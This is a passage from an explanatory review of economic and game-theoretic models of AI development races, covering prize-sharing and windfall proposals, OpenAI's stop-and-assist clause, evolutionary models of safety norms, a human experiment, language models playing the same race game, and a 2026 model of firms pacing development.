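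Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's safety counts. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, each side bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness, and both become less careful. This version seems to fit AI better, since several developers train and release powerful models at about the same time.

The order of the teams is fixed in both models, so no team can catch up by waiting. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets competitors learn over time and decide in each period whether to use a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. The trailing party waits if enmity is moderate or if it is hopelessly behind. It gambles if enmity is high and it is fairly capable, and in that case the shared risk falls when it catches up. Under the 2013 formula, by contrast, a smaller margin always makes the leader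 less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that safety research can partly defeat its own purpose, because a party with a safer version of a technology may use it sooner or choose a more powerful version.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces capability and luck with budgets. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and any AI that arrives is more likely to be disastrous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that reaches it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a firm that stays out would still suffer from a disaster, so it may as well try to win.

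In such a crowded race, giving each firm more resources makes disaster more likely. With few firms, it can make disaster less likely, because they spend some of the extra money on safety. This complicates the advice to restrict computing power. The paper also finds that a firm can gain by binding itself to go slowly, because rivals who believe the commitment have less reason to hurry.

In all of these models, the race ends when somebody wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes another 2026 model, in which the race continues and hidden capabilities can make it harder for firms to hold back.

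### How sharing the prize would work

Enmity is perhaps the easiest quantity in the 2013 model to change by agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. The model has no payments between teams, but adding one shows what sharing the prize could achieve.

Both teams in the earlier race, which had a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, could promise that the winner will give the other a tenth of its prize. If the AI works, the winner then keeps 0.9 and the loser gets 0.6 instead of 0.5. The second team has less to gain by overtaking, so the leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.6. Even after giving up a tenth of the prize, the leader can expect 0.54, compared with 0.4 before, because its AI is more likely to work. If they promise a sixth of the prize, the leader can take every precaution and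 expect 0.83.

A promise to share the prize makes a rival more patient only if the rival believes it. By the time the payment is due, the winner's AI already works and the rival can no longer overtake it. The winner would then be giving up a sixth of everything it has gained and getting nothing in return. A rival that foresees this will ignore the promise and race as before. Every proposal of this kind therefore needs to explain who or what would make the winner pay, or keep the loser from coming back.

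A payment can compensate a company whose enmity comes from fear of losing revenue, but it does little if the company's managers think a particular rival would misuse the technology or gain power over everybody else.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI, which amounts to declaring very low enmity.

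The 2013 model gives a reason to value such a promise. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's margin is 0.1, so its safety is 0.2. If the second team drops out, the leader's margin over the third is 0.4 and its safety rises to 0.8. The team that dropped out also benefits, as its expected payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

But once the leader has relaxed, the second team could re-enter with a safety level just under 0.7, win, and get almost 0.7. The leader can be careful without risking defeat only if it is sure the second team will stay out. The promise to assist may matter more than the promise to stop, because a company that has handed over its researchers and computers can't return to the race as easily as one that has merely paused.

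The charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to building AGI, and gave rivals no right to enforce the promise. OpenAI's legal structure provided some enforcement. From 2019, investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's duty to the charter ahead of their financial stake, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could act if it abandoned its charitable purpose, though they might have found it hard to prove that a particular rival had met so loose a condition.

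The letter opposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control, and listed the fate of the stop-and-assist promise under the new structure as "unknown". OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general in October 2025 kept the nonprofit in charge. However, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that criticizes the arrangement. If a rival came close to AGI, nearly the same people would have to agree, as directors of both the charity and the company, to leave the race and give up the revenue.

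OpenAI still had the clause on its website in June 2026, but its newer principles commit it to less than stepping aside. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. It also reserves the right to change the principles. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* compares the two texts and notes that the new one does not mention stepping aside. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) named the new principles as the ones that guide its work.

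In November the company took a more favorable view of rivalry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and it proposes shared safety standards. If every developer stepped aside for the leader, one organization would control the technology, and a rival may reasonably fear that as much as an accident. But a company that holds this view has a reason not to stop competing and assist the leader, and a leader who reads the statement may doubt that it will.

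The condition may be met soon. The open letter quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as expecting AGI during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. If he is right, some project should be within two years of success by January 2027. A rival deciding in 2027 how careful to be would be unwise to count on the 2018 promise.

### The Windfall Clause

A different proposal, the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020, would commit AI companies in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI for the common good. Its main attraction is the timing, because a company that doesn't know whether it will ever make such profits gives up little by signing. Each company also knows that its competitors have signed.

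Who receives the money makes a large difference to the race. In the earlier example, paying a tenth of the prize to the losing team raised the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.6. If the tenth goes to the public instead, and the loser doesn't value that, the leader's safety rises only to 0.45, because winning is worth slightly less but losing is as bad as before. A donation slows a race much less than a payment to the rival, though it helps more if the losing company values what the donation funds.

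The version of the clause in later race models is a payment to the rival. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes it as an equal split between leader and follower. Kapelko builds on a 2025 model by Tan, in which two developers watch the value of AGI rise and decide when to build it. Building is worth the risk only above one threshold value, but each developer will rush to be first above a second threshold, which can be lower. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because both developers race there even though the winner should expect to lose by building.

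Suppose building costs 1, a disaster costs everyone 10, and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If the winner takes everything, building is worthwhile only when AGI is worth at least 3.75, but the developers rush once it is worth 1.25. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize, they wait until AGI is worth 2.5, though they should wait until 5. At a 40 percent share, both thresholds are 6.25, so there is no longer a range of values in which the developers rush too early. At an equal split, neither has any reason to rush. A share of about a tenth, which helped considerably in the first example, would achieve little here, so how much developers need to promise the follower depends heavily on the model.

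A large promise is also harder to keep. Kapelko objects that the clause needs an authority with the power to enforce it, and that none exists for the whole world. The objection is strongest between countries. A court can enforce a contract against a company whose assets it can reach, so two American developers could sign one. Enforcement is harder when AI has made the winner so rich or so important to its government that no court will enforce the clause, and this is the kind of winner whose profits the clause is meant to share.

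The promise can also fail long before there is a windfall to share. OpenAI's 2019 structure resembled a windfall clause: it capped what investors could earn and assigned everything above the cap to the nonprofit. By April 2025, according to *Not for Private Gain*, investors had reportedly made new funding conditional on removing the cap. Nobody had earned a windfall yet, but the company needed the money to stay in the race.

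One way around the problem is to share technology during the race, while each side can still respond if the other cheats. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modeled a pact in which the trailing party gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They don't need a court to enforce the pact, because each can stop cooperating if the other does. But when the rewards for being first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two parties is the right size.

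### A paid intermediary between developers

Kapelko also proposes that developers pay into a safety fund each time they trade through an independent intermediary. The intermediary would find pairs of companies with something to offer each other, such as spare computing power, data, or technical discoveries that do not compete directly. It would arrange the deal and charge a fee, which would fund alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

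The companies would join voluntarily because arranging such deals themselves is expensive. Each would have to find out what the other has without revealing its own secrets, and they would have to agree on who owns the results and check that both sides comply. A company does better by using the intermediary as long as the fee is lower than these costs and lower than the gain from the deal.

Helping developers cooperate in this way would normally increase the risk, since they would reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Kapelko therefore sets the fee equal to the expected harm from the speed-up. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, and a carbon tax is the usual example. To calculate the fee, the intermediary would need to know how much harm a disaster would do and how much each month of delay reduces its probability. Kapelko admits that no accepted measure exists and compares the difficulty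 to that of estimating the social cost of carbon.

After one successful deal, the two companies know each other and could cut out the intermediary, which would respond by excluding them from future deals. Suppose there is one deal a year, each company gains $100 million from it before the fee, and each company's half of the fee is $20 million. A company that cheats once saves $20 million but then loses $80 million a year. If it values each year's profits at 90 percent of the previous year's, the lost deals are worth $720 million to it, so it will not cheat.

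This works only while the company expects many more deals. In the same example, the company gains by cheating if it values next year's deals at less than 20 percent of this year's. A developer that expects to finish within months, and not to need anyone else's spare computers afterwards, could easily value them at less than that. Kapelko assumes that developers care a great deal about future deals, which is reasonable in the middle of a race but least so at the end.

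Kapelko answers that the fund's research should have closed the suicide region by then. As the research makes AI safer, the value at which building becomes worthwhile falls, until the region disappears. In the model this always happens eventually, but it is hard to speed up. In the case Kapelko has in mind, where the fund pays for most of the progress in safety, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait by only about 29 percent.

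However, the region closes because disasters have become unlikely, and the prize for being first is still there. With the numbers used above, a developer that would take the whole prize by winning would still rush to build a perfectly safe AI if AGI were worth more than the cost of building it. Kapelko's claim that the leader's advantage would effectively vanish doesn't follow from the payoffs in the model. A race to build something safe would be much less alarming. The fund therefore makes a race less dangerous without making anyone less eager to win it, and a developer that doubts the safety research has as much reason to hurry as before.

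The scheme also depends on which research the fund pays for, because some alignment research makes models more capable as well as safer. Kapelko shows that if too much of the money goes to such research, arranging more deals cannot make the plan work, and a well-funded intermediary would be worse than none. The proposed safeguard is to publish how closely each grant's work tracks general capability and to refuse projects above a limit.

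Even if the grants were perfect, one company might make a sudden breakthrough before the fund has achieved enough. The intermediary can punish a company only by excluding it from future deals, which would hardly matter to a company that had made such a breakthrough. Kapelko leaves this problem open.

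## Repeated races: an evolutionary model and experiments with people and language models

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its precautions once, and the team with the highest score wins the race. Real developers face the choice again with every model they train, and they can see how others' choices turn out. *To regulate or not* (journal version 2020), by Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, models both features. Its companies imitate whoever is doing better instead of working out an equilibrium, and the model shows which habits spread.

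### How the race works

Two companies race to dominate a field of AI by completing *W* steps of development. In each round, a company works either safely or unsafely. Safe work moves it forward one step and costs it *c*. Unsafe work has no such cost and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The companies also share a market income of *b* in every round, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize, *B*, which they split if they finish together.

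A company that always works unsafely has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability is *p*/2 for a company that works unsafely in only half the rounds.

In the model's main example, the race takes 100 steps, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, safety costs 1 a round, the market pays 4 a round and the prize is 10,000. Two safe companies finish together after 100 rounds. Each earns 50 a round from its half of the prize and 2 from the market, minus 1 for safety, for a total of 51. Two unsafe companies finish in two thirds of the time, so each earns 75 a round from its half of the prize, or 77 with market income, if they avoid a setback. An unsafe company that races a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 152.4 a round, again if it avoids a setback. The safe company earns 0.6.

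These are the average payoffs per round once the risk of a setback is included:

| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

The model has a population of 100 companies that race in pairs. From time to time, one company compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much more the other company earns and β (beta) is how strongly companies respond to success. With a β of 0.1, a company copies an equally successful one half the time, and one that earns 20 more 88 percent of the time. Occasionally a company tries a strategy at random, so no strategy can disappear permanently. The model gives the share of time that the population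 spends on each strategy.

### When safety spreads by itself

Companies would earn more if they all worked safely than if they all worked unsafely whenever the chance of a setback exceeded 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 percent in the example. But safe work spreads by imitation only when the chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent.

The higher figure comes from a population in which half the companies are safe and half are unsafe. The strategy that earns more in such a population is more likely to take over. A safe company earns 51 from half its races and 0.6 from the rest, an average of 25.8. An unsafe company averages 45.9 if the chance of a setback is 60 percent, but 11.5 if that chance is 90 percent.

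There are therefore three ranges of risk. Above 78 percent, companies learn to be careful without any rule. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all earn more by being careful, yet they end up careless. Below 33 percent, they would all earn more by being careless, so a rule that forced them to be careful would leave them poorer. The paper concludes that regulation helps only in the middle range, and that regulators should find out which range a technology is in before they act.

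The middle range contains both games introduced at the beginning. At a 60 percent risk, a company facing a safe rival gets 61 by being unsafe and 51 by being safe, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 67 percent, being safe becomes the better response to a safe rival, which makes the game an assurance game. But up to 78 percent, imitation still leads the population to unsafe work, because a company that is safe alone gets almost nothing. The companies here lack low exposure, one of the five conditions that Askell and colleagues listed.

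The ranges depend on how much time safety takes. If unsafe work is only 10 percent faster, the middle range runs from 9 to 70 percent. So when safety takes little extra time, carelessness is good for everybody only in the small range below 9 percent. This doesn't make companies careful, though, because even a slight advantage in speed wins the whole prize.

In this model, "better for everybody" means only that the companies' average payoff is higher. Customers and bystanders are not counted, so the claim that compulsory safety does harm at low risk is about developers' profits. If each company's setback also took 77 a round from the public, as much as the company itself would lose, unsafe work by everyone would be worth its risks only below about 17 percent, half the previous boundary. Customers might also gain from faster products, which would raise the boundary. The boundaries stay the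 same in the paper's variant where a setback also hurts the rival, but a safe company that is losing to an unsafe one earns only 0.6 a round, so it has very little to lose.

### Why retaliation comes too late

In many repeated games, players can protect cooperation by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Including this strategy in the evolutionary model made no difference in a short race. A company that plays this way against an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so it loses the prize. Repeated dealings can therefore fail to restrain companies even when each sees every move its rival makes.

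Exposure does not help much either. In the model, outsiders catch an unsafe company with some probability in each round, and the company then loses that round's market income. But that income is at most 2.4, whereas the prize is worth up to 150 a round. A $1 million fine on a large developer would likewise be small compared with what it could gain by winning.

Retaliation works much better in a long race. If dominance is a million steps away, the same prize is worth only a hundredth of a unit per round, so companies depend mainly on their market income. A company that copies its rival can then punish carelessness for thousands of rounds. In the paper's example, this may deter too much risk-taking. If nobody is ever caught, the copying strategy beats unsafe work once the chance of a setback passes 25 percent, although the companies would earn more by all being unsafe until it reaches 50 percent.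 Between those figures, the paper recommends that policymakers encourage risk-taking. This advice can therefore reverse depending on how far away the prize is, which AI developers disagree about.

Adding competitors makes a short race worse. With five companies, safety spreads on its own only if the chance of a setback is above 94 percent, while the lower boundary stays at 33 percent. A single unsafe company can take the prize from the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

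The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out some effects of carelessness. For instance, accidents might delay the whole field by making people distrust AI, but the number of steps in the model never changes. The model also treats the pursuit of dominance as a single race, though a goal such as AGI would require companies to solve several problems on different timescales.

### Slowing cheats and helping careful rivals

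If speed decides the race, companies might influence one another by changing each other's speed. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added companies that always work safely and slow down any rival that doesn't. In practice, a company might report a rival's misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to share its work. Slowing a rival also slows the company that does it.

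Such sanctions reduce unsafe work in the middle range of risk, even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. In an extreme case, the punisher brings both companies to a standstill. Neither earns anything from that race, but the punisher still does well whenever it meets another safe company, so punishers have the advantage over unsafe companies throughout the middle range. However, safe companies that don't punish do just as well as punishers while nobody is cheating, and unsafe companies can later exploit them, so some unsafe work remains.

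Rewards are usually weaker. In this version, a safe company speeds up other safe companies by sharing staff or knowledge, which slows it down somewhat. It gains an advantage over unsafe companies only if the help speeds up the receiver more than it slows the giver. If helping slows the giver by 1.5 steps a round and speeds up the receiver by 3, companies that reward one another can beat unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 44 percent, instead of 78 percent. But companies that accept help and give none do even better, so the givers soon become rare. Until then, they help safe work displace unsafe work.

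Where the risk is low, cheap and powerful sanctions can stop companies from working fast even though they would all earn more by doing so. Rewards have the advantage of avoiding this. The paper therefore recommends rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions when it is clearly dangerous, as with new aircraft designs. This advice is less convincing for frontier AI, because it is based on the profits that companies lose through too much caution and leaves out the harm that too little caution would do to other people.

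### Voluntary commitments and what they need

A year later, much the same group looked for a way to restrain companies in the middle range of risk without restraining them at low risk. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) let companies offer a pledge before they race, which takes effect only if both sign. A company that signs and then works unsafely risks a sanction, while one that refuses to sign can work as fast as it likes without punishment.

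The signatories who hold the scheme together are safe with one another and unsafe with everyone else. At a 60 percent risk of a setback, two of them get 51 each. If one of them meets a company that refused, both race and each gets 30.8, which is also what two refusers get. Refusing therefore gains nothing, and signing pays as soon as there is another signatory to meet. At a 20 percent risk, two signatories still get 51 but two refusers get 61.6, so companies do better not to sign. The same scheme produces caution in one case and speed in the other, and no regulator has to estimate the risk. (These sums leave out the small cost that the authors attach to making a pledge.)

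Agreements are vulnerable to a company that signs and then cheats. At a 60 percent risk, it gets a payoff of 61 against a trusting partner, instead of the 51 it would get by keeping its word. The partner must be able to notice the cheating and respond in a way that hurts the cheat more than itself. In one example, a sanction cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5. If imposing the sanction slows the partner from 1 step a round to 0.7, the partner still wins. If it stops the partner completely, the cheat wins. Han and colleagues found that cheats could survive in the population when sanctions were of this second kind.

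An outside institution can impose the sanctions instead, with similar results. This also avoids relying on signatories to punish each other, when those that keep their own promises may prefer to leave the punishing to others. The authors expect ordinary contracts to be enough to enforce such pledges, in contrast to the Windfall Clause, which needs more elaborate legal arrangements. But a contract is of little use if nobody can tell whether a company has skipped its safety work, and the model assumes that a signatory always knows what its partner did in the previous round.

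It is also harder to see how the scheme would work with more than two companies. In the model, a signatory can be careful in its race with one rival and careless in its race with another, but a real developer releases the same AI system into competition with all its rivals at once. If four of five companies sign, they must either be careful while the fifth races ahead or treat the pledge as void, which lets any single company veto it. The authors expected their results to hold for larger groups but left pledges among several parties for later work.

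### An experiment with people

These results all follow from assumptions about how companies behave. To see what people would do, Fernández Domingos and Han turned the race into an online game and reported the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and put them in pairs, with each participant playing a company. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people in 172 pairs made after the first round.

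In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. As in the model, each player immediately received 1 unit if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player received 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

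Only a winner, or a player tied for first place, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60. After the first round, people in these groups chose the unsafe option about equally often, 56.4 and 55.8 percent of the time. The researchers also expected a person's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

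The rules may partly explain the first failure. In a nine-round game, two players who are always safe tie and get 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 units before any setback. The chance of a setback is then only one ninth of the maximum, so the player earns about 103 units on average in the 60 percent group and 99 in the 90 percent group. In both groups, one unsafe move earns much more than none, and the higher maximum barely reduces the gain.

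The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people were not behaving as the original model predicted. Its members chose the unsafe option 64.0 percent of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups in a simple comparison. But the samples also differed in other ways. In the 10 percent group, 67 of the 97 people were South African, compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60 percent group. Once the analysis took nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk into account, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

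The findings that gave the paper its title are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The clearest is that the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the rival's last move was unsafe as when it was safe, after accounting for the player's own last move and position in the race. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later, but this link was weaker.

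The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just been safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. When a player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, a larger lead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. The paper also warns that these associations do not establish cause and effect, because every move depends on the whole history of the game.

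Both tendencies make sense as ways of winning this game. If two players are level and only one plays unsafe, the other falls half a step behind. A player who is behind when the game ends gets no prize and faces no setback, so playing safe from behind protects very little. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a fear of losing from an understanding of the rules.

### Language models in the same game

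In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven large language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. Each model played against copies of itself, and the researchers compared 60 records from each model with 340 from the people in the earlier experiment.

Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were 22 and 33 percent. Three of Google's Gemini models, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite, chose it most often, between 73 and 83 percent of the time.

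The averages hide very different ways of playing. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe on nearly every move when the maximum risk was 10 percent and on hardly any when it was 90 percent, so its average describes neither case. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every risk level. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, though Gemini 3 Flash was still unsafe 54 percent of the time at the highest level. People responded mainly to their opponent's last move, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that seemed to do the same.

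The researchers also sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. People's games included all eleven, whereas every game by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two. This difference is less surprising because the human records came from hundreds of people who met different opponents, while each set of model records came from one system playing itself.

For races with three, four and five players, the researchers used only the two OpenAI models:

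| Players in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

Neither model's rate of unsafe choices rose steadily as the group grew. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe far more often in these races than in the two-player game, as the theory of larger races might suggest, but group size may not be the cause. Pham and colleagues ran no matching two-player races, and adding players also changed the payments in each round and lengthened the instructions. They drew no conclusion about the effect of group size, and ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size would hardly have been enough to support one.

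The larger races also gave mixed evidence on how falling behind affects safety. GPT-5-nano was unsafe on 20 percent of its moves when leading or tied for the lead and on 33 percent when last. When the researchers described the company's executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, and the model was unsafe on 63 percent of its moves when leading and 50 percent when last. This may be partly because a player that is often unsafe moves faster and so is more likely to be in the lead.

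Changing that description of the executive from the most cautious version to the boldest raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. People's measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

The researchers also tested whether a model could follow the game by asking Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 685 questions about it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters could also change its play, depending on which letter stood for which option. Qwen was not one of the seven models compared with people, and larger models may well follow the game better. The researchers did not run the same test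 on those seven, so it is unclear whether their choices reflect strategy or a reaction to the words.

### What this says about companies

The £2 prize is a reason to be cautious about the result, though the direction of the bias is hard to judge. People may take more risks with small sums than a board would with a company's future. But a manager whose company is losing customers to a rival has a much stronger reason to hurry than someone who might miss a small bonus.

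The game's missing features probably matter more than the money. Players could not talk, sign an agreement or inspect each other's work, so the experiment did not test the voluntary commitments recommended in the theoretical work. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the game cannot show how people respond to the central worry about frontier AI, which is that one company's carelessness could harm its rivals and everybody else. Players also saw every move their opponent made, whereas a developer usually has to guess how much testing a competitor has done.

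The experiment is more informative about the theory. Fernández Domingos and Han updated the model for their game, with four strategies that differ in their first move and in whether they copy the rival. As Pham and colleagues reconstructed it, the main version predicts 99 percent unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at 60 percent, and 2 percent at 90 percent. People's choices barely changed between 60 and 90 percent risk. The model came closest to the data when the researchers made imitation respond only weakly to success and added more random behavior. These changes may be realistic for people playing an unfamiliar game once, but they remove the sharp boundaries that made the theory useful for deciding when to regulate.

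Imitation is a doubtful assumption for frontier developers. There are only a few of them, not a hundred, and a company that loses the race for a decisive prize may have no later race in which to use what it learned. Companies can also look ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that do so, each choosing its speed strategically at every moment. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) list how companies interact with users and regulators among the questions that still need modeling.

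The language models are even weaker stand-ins for companies. Five of the seven were small, inexpensive versions. A researcher could have made AI developers look cautious or reckless by choosing GPT-5-nano or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to play them, or by adding a sentence about an executive's character.

People responded to their rival's last move, which is the finding most worth testing further. If managers do the same, one visible lapse could spread through the industry, and reliable evidence of a rival's caution could slow that spread. The existing experiment only suggests this. Fernández Domingos and Han propose new versions of the game with monitoring, commitments or a coordinated slowdown, which could show whether these measures stop players from answering one unsafe move with another.

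## A 2026 model of when competing firms slow down on their own

People in the laboratory race tended to respond to an unsafe move with one of their own. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask whether the prospect of such a response could keep profit-seeking firms at a safe pace without government enforcement. They wrote the paper after people in the industry had begun calling for slower development. In their model, a firm that pulls ahead earns more for as long as it stays ahead, but it never wins the race outright.

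### Speeds, danger and profits

Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). A safety threshold marks the highest capability that is still safe. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Racing means developing at speed 1. Once a firm has reached the threshold, pacing means developing at speed *g*, so that its capability rises as fast as the threshold.

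A disaster can happen only once the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Both firms then face a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. This rate depends only on the more advanced firm, and it may increase with that firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profit rises with its own capability, at a rate α (alpha), and falls with its rival's, at a smaller rate β (beta). Suppose that α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and time is in years. If one firm races while its rival stands still, the racing firm's profit grows at a rate of 50 percent a year and the rival's shrinks at 30 percent. If both race, each firm's profit grows at 20 percent. Suppose also that *g* is 0.5 and that the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.25, so a dollar earned a year from now is worth about 78 cents today.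 These numbers are illustrative.

### When pacing pays

Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 a year. If that profit grows at rate *m* and is discounted at rate *r*, its total present value is 1/(*r* − *m*). If both firms pace, they move at half speed and their profits grow at 10 percent a year. With a discount rate of 25 percent, pacing is then worth 1/(0.25 − 0.10), or 6.67, to each firm.

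If both firms race, profits grow at 20 percent, but a constant hazard reduces their value as a higher discount rate would. So racing is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.20 + hazard), which is 10 if the hazard is 0.05 a year and 5 if it is 0.15.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard, the yearly risk of losing everything, is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.10 here. This cutoff is the extra growth the firms get by racing together. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoff because it applies equally to both plans.

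Below the cutoff, racing is better for both firms than pacing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing may still be terrible for everyone else. At a hazard of 0.05, ten years of racing bring a 39 percent chance of disaster, and the firms accept that risk because they count only their profits.

If the hazard starts at zero at the threshold and rises steadily as the firms move past it, the model uses a weighted average of the hazards they would face along the way. In the example, pacing becomes worthwhile once each unit of capability above the threshold adds about 0.043 to the yearly hazard. At that slope, the hazard would reach about 0.11 after five years of racing and 0.21 after ten. Because most of the danger comes late, the result depends on how patient the firms are. At a discount rate of 0.35 instead of 0.25, the slope would have to be about 0.064 before the firms preferred to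 pace.

### How firms hold each other to the pace

A firm that paces needs a plan for when its rival does not, so the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers every position the firms could be in. When the firms are level and below the threshold, they race up to it and then pace. If they are somewhat above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are very far above it, they keep racing, because pausing would sacrifice too much growth and still leave them in danger for too long.

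When one firm is behind, it races until it catches up, and the leader decides whether to let it. If the leader holds to the threshold, it loses its lead, but the two firms will pace together once they are level. If the leader races, it keeps its lead, but both firms face the danger.

In the example, suppose the hazard is 0.15 and the leader is at the threshold with a lead of half a year, so the follower would need half a year at full speed to reach the leader's present capability. While the leader paces, the gap closes at half a unit a year, and the follower catches up in one year. Waiting is worth 5.80 times the leader's current yearly profit and racing on is worth 5 times, so the leader waits. If its lead were more than about 1.16 years, it would race.

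In this model, a big lead makes the leader less willing to slow down, because slowing down means letting the rival catch up, and a leader that is far ahead gives up more profit when that happens. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a bigger lead made the leader safer.

Under a harsher rule, both firms pace until either one breaks the pace, and then both race forever. This threat can also sustain permanent pacing if pacing is worth at least as much as racing and the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff explained below. Retaliation came too late in the short evolutionary race, but this model has no finish line, so a firm that breaks the pace still has years of future profits to lose when its rival responds.

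### Why both racing and pacing can last

If two firms are level and one will race whatever happens, the other has no reason to slow down. The racing firm would still determine the danger, so the slower firm would face the same hazard and earn less.

A leading firm can reduce the danger by slowing down, but against such a rival the reduction lasts only until the rival catches up. With the half-year lead from the example, slowing down is then worth 4.57 to the leader, while racing on is worth 5. Slowing down was worth 5.80 when the leader expected the follower to pace afterwards, so the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do.

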